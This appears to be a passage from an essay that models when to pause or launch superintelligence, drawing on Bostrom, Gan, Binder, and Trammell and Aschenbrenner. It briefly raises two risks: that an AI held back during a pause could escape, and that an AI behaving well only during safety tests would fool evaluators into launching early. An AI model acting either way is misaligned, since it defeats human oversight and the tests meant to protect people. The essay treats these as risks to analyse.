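Once actors can build a dangerous system, a pause can make part of the gap less dangerous, but it can't delay the start. If only one of the five actors pauses, the hazard rate falls from 5% a year to 4%. Suppose instead that all five stop for the first two years of a four-year gap, and that secret work and accidents leave a hazard rate of 0.5% a year during the pause. The total risk then falls from 18% to about 10%. If the pause also makes alignment arrive a year earlier, the risk falls to about 6%.

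A pause could also make the remaining years more dangerous. If the chips and algorithms that accumulated during it doubled the hazard rate for the last two years, the total risk would be 19%, slightly higher than with no pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this buildup among the ways a pause could backfire.

Other problems on Bostrom's list would change who builds AI. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military, which would raise the hazard rate per actor even if there were fewer actors. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

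### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

The basic formula covers *state hazard*, the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. It leaves out *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a more capable system whose behavior nobody knows. State hazard depends on how long people spend at each level of capability, while step hazard depends on how far they advance. Gan explains that slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make the next step safer. Stopping removes step hazard during the pause, but existing systems remain dangerous.

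Suppose five actors are deciding how long to pause. Their current systems create a state hazard of 5% a year. The next step would carry a 30% risk if they took it today, but safety research halves that risk every year. If they survive the step, they will be safe.

| Wait before the step | Risk while waiting | Risk of the step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 year | 5% | 15% | 19% |
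| 2 years | 10% | 7.5% | 16% |
| 4 years | 18% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 10 years | 39% | Almost 0% | 39% |

Total risk is lowest with a wait of a little over two years, after which each extra month adds more risk than it removes. If the state hazard were only 1% a year, the best wait would be over four years and total risk would fall to about 6%. Making existing systems safer to keep is therefore valuable partly because it gives researchers more time to work on the next ones.

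Binder (2021) studied a similar tradeoff in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Actors who care mainly about their own survival would rationally accept even more risk. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. If a technique halves the danger of a launch, a selfish actor that had been waiting might now launch. The hazard rate therefore can't always be treated as independent of the number of actors willing to take the risk.

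Gan applies both kinds of hazard to one AI company during takeoff. The company has to keep its risk below about 1% a month. It also can't delay any milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Without new safety work, its final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. This would take about 17 months if they used all the company's compute.

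The company does much of this work before advancing, then follows its original path. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a year later the company needs only an eighth of its compute for the capabilities research that would have taken half, and can use more of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

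The drop from 75% to 8% depends on a productivity figure that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the true productivity is less than 57% of that figure, no plan can meet both limits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that whether slower research adds or removes risk depends on the hazard rates and the productivity of safety research. A government cannot learn from either result how productive that research actually is.

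### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence if the goal is to benefit people alive today. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching immediately is then better than never launching unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives 42 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

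He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting has a cost because about 2.5% of people die from ordinary causes each year. In this model, the best waiting times are:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
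| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are usually justified when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Launching at the time recommended in the model still carries a lot of risk. If research reduces the danger by 10% a year, the recommended time is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At 50% a year, it is when the risk has fallen to about 3%.

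Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI is available from a pause between its arrival and its full launch. He expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In one case, AGI is available now with a 50% risk. Safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts the risk to about 26%. Five more years would only reduce it to about 20%.

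In these models, it is often best to reach AGI faster as well. Suppose AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and safety research before then reduces it by 5% a year. The best option in Bostrom's calculation is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

This recommendation conflicts with the case for a pause before the danger starts because Bostrom assumes that safety research works much better once AGI exists. It also requires the developer to keep AGI unlaunched for more than a year. During that time the AI could escape, someone could steal it, or a competitor could launch first. Bostrom does consider a more dangerous world in which the yearly chance of death doubles to 5% when AGI is available. This shortens the best pause from 5 years to 1.3 if AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 95%.

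Another version allows for uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Bostrom gives equal probability to seven initial risk levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. Without any safety progress, one passed test would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%. The best plan is to launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

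Tests improve the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. They lengthen the average wait by as much as 1.9 years in one scenario and shorten it by as much as 2.1 years in another. A flexible plan therefore seems better than a fixed launch date, as long as developers act on the test results. But if an AI behaves well only during tests, it will pass too often and people will launch too early.

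### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most important objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Full Speed Ahead!* that people care about those who will live after them, and that most wouldn't accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

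A commenter in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that accepting a large risk follows almost automatically from the moral assumption that only people alive today matter, if only AI can greatly extend their lives. The same reasoning could have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this the right moral view, but that it could be part of a more complicated one. He also argued that governments care much more about their current citizens than about all the people who might ever live. That seems true, but most people think extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Even a modest concern for future generations could justify a longer wait, because they would lose everything in an extinction but little if superintelligence arrived a few years later.

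The waiting times also depend on whether there is another way to extend life. When Bostrom assumes that deaths fall to the post-AGI rate as soon as AGI is available but not yet launched, the best pause for a 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also care more about the distant future, it grows to almost 15 years. Bostrom doesn't treat his results as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

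In other economic models, the benefits of AI justify less extinction risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would accept very little extinction risk if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. This remains true no matter how much AI speeds up economic growth.

### Whether faster progress could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) looks at humanity's long-term survival instead of the lifespans of people alive today, and still finds that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk. In the paper's first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous period before reaching safety, getting through it faster leaves less time for a catastrophe. For example, a risk of 1% a year adds up to 18% over twenty years. If progress is twice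 as fast, the period lasts ten years and the total risk is 10%.

This works only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Stopping forever at a technology level with some danger also makes a catastrophe certain eventually, though it could take a very long time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous by itself. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

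In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts falling in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because the skipped years aren't very dangerous. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

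The main problem with applying this to AI is that alignment may not speed up along with everything else. In the earlier example, a dangerous system was five years away and alignment nine, so the gap was four years and the risk 18%. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the dangerous system arrives in 2.5 years and alignment in 4.5, so the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to 10%. If only capabilities research goes twice as fast, the dangerous system arrives in 2.5 years but alignment still takes nine, so the gap grows to 6.5 years and the risk rises to 28%.

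Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this problem. In one of their examples, safety improves at a fixed pace while the rest of technology accelerates. Humanity has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough, but if it grows too quickly, the total hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Their argument for faster progress therefore supports speeding up capabilities only if alignment speeds up enough too.

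The results are more mixed for danger that comes from developing new technologies rather than having them. If each development is equally risky at any speed, going faster doesn't change the total risk. If doing several at once makes each one more dangerous, going faster can raise the total. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the square of the speed of progress. Doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total hazard doubles. A rushed takeoff could be like this if people have less time to check each new AI before building the next.

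Even then, good policy could make faster progress safer by leading governments to spend more on safety. But competition may prevent this. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an older version of the paper, one commenter argued that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. This fits the AI race fairly well, since some of the world's richest companies and countries lead it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

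Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to X-Risk and Growth*, doubted that rushing through the dangerous period would work if the peak hazard were high enough. Going faster still reduces the total hazard in the simplest model, but the remaining risk could be enormous. It may then be better to delay entering the dangerous period and use the time to make it safer. If the hazard rate before that period is 0.1% a year, as in the simulation, a twenty-year delay carries a risk of about 2%, so it lowers the total risk if research during the delay reduces the later risk by more than that. Once five actors can build a dangerous system, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year, a twenty-year delay carries a risk of 63%.
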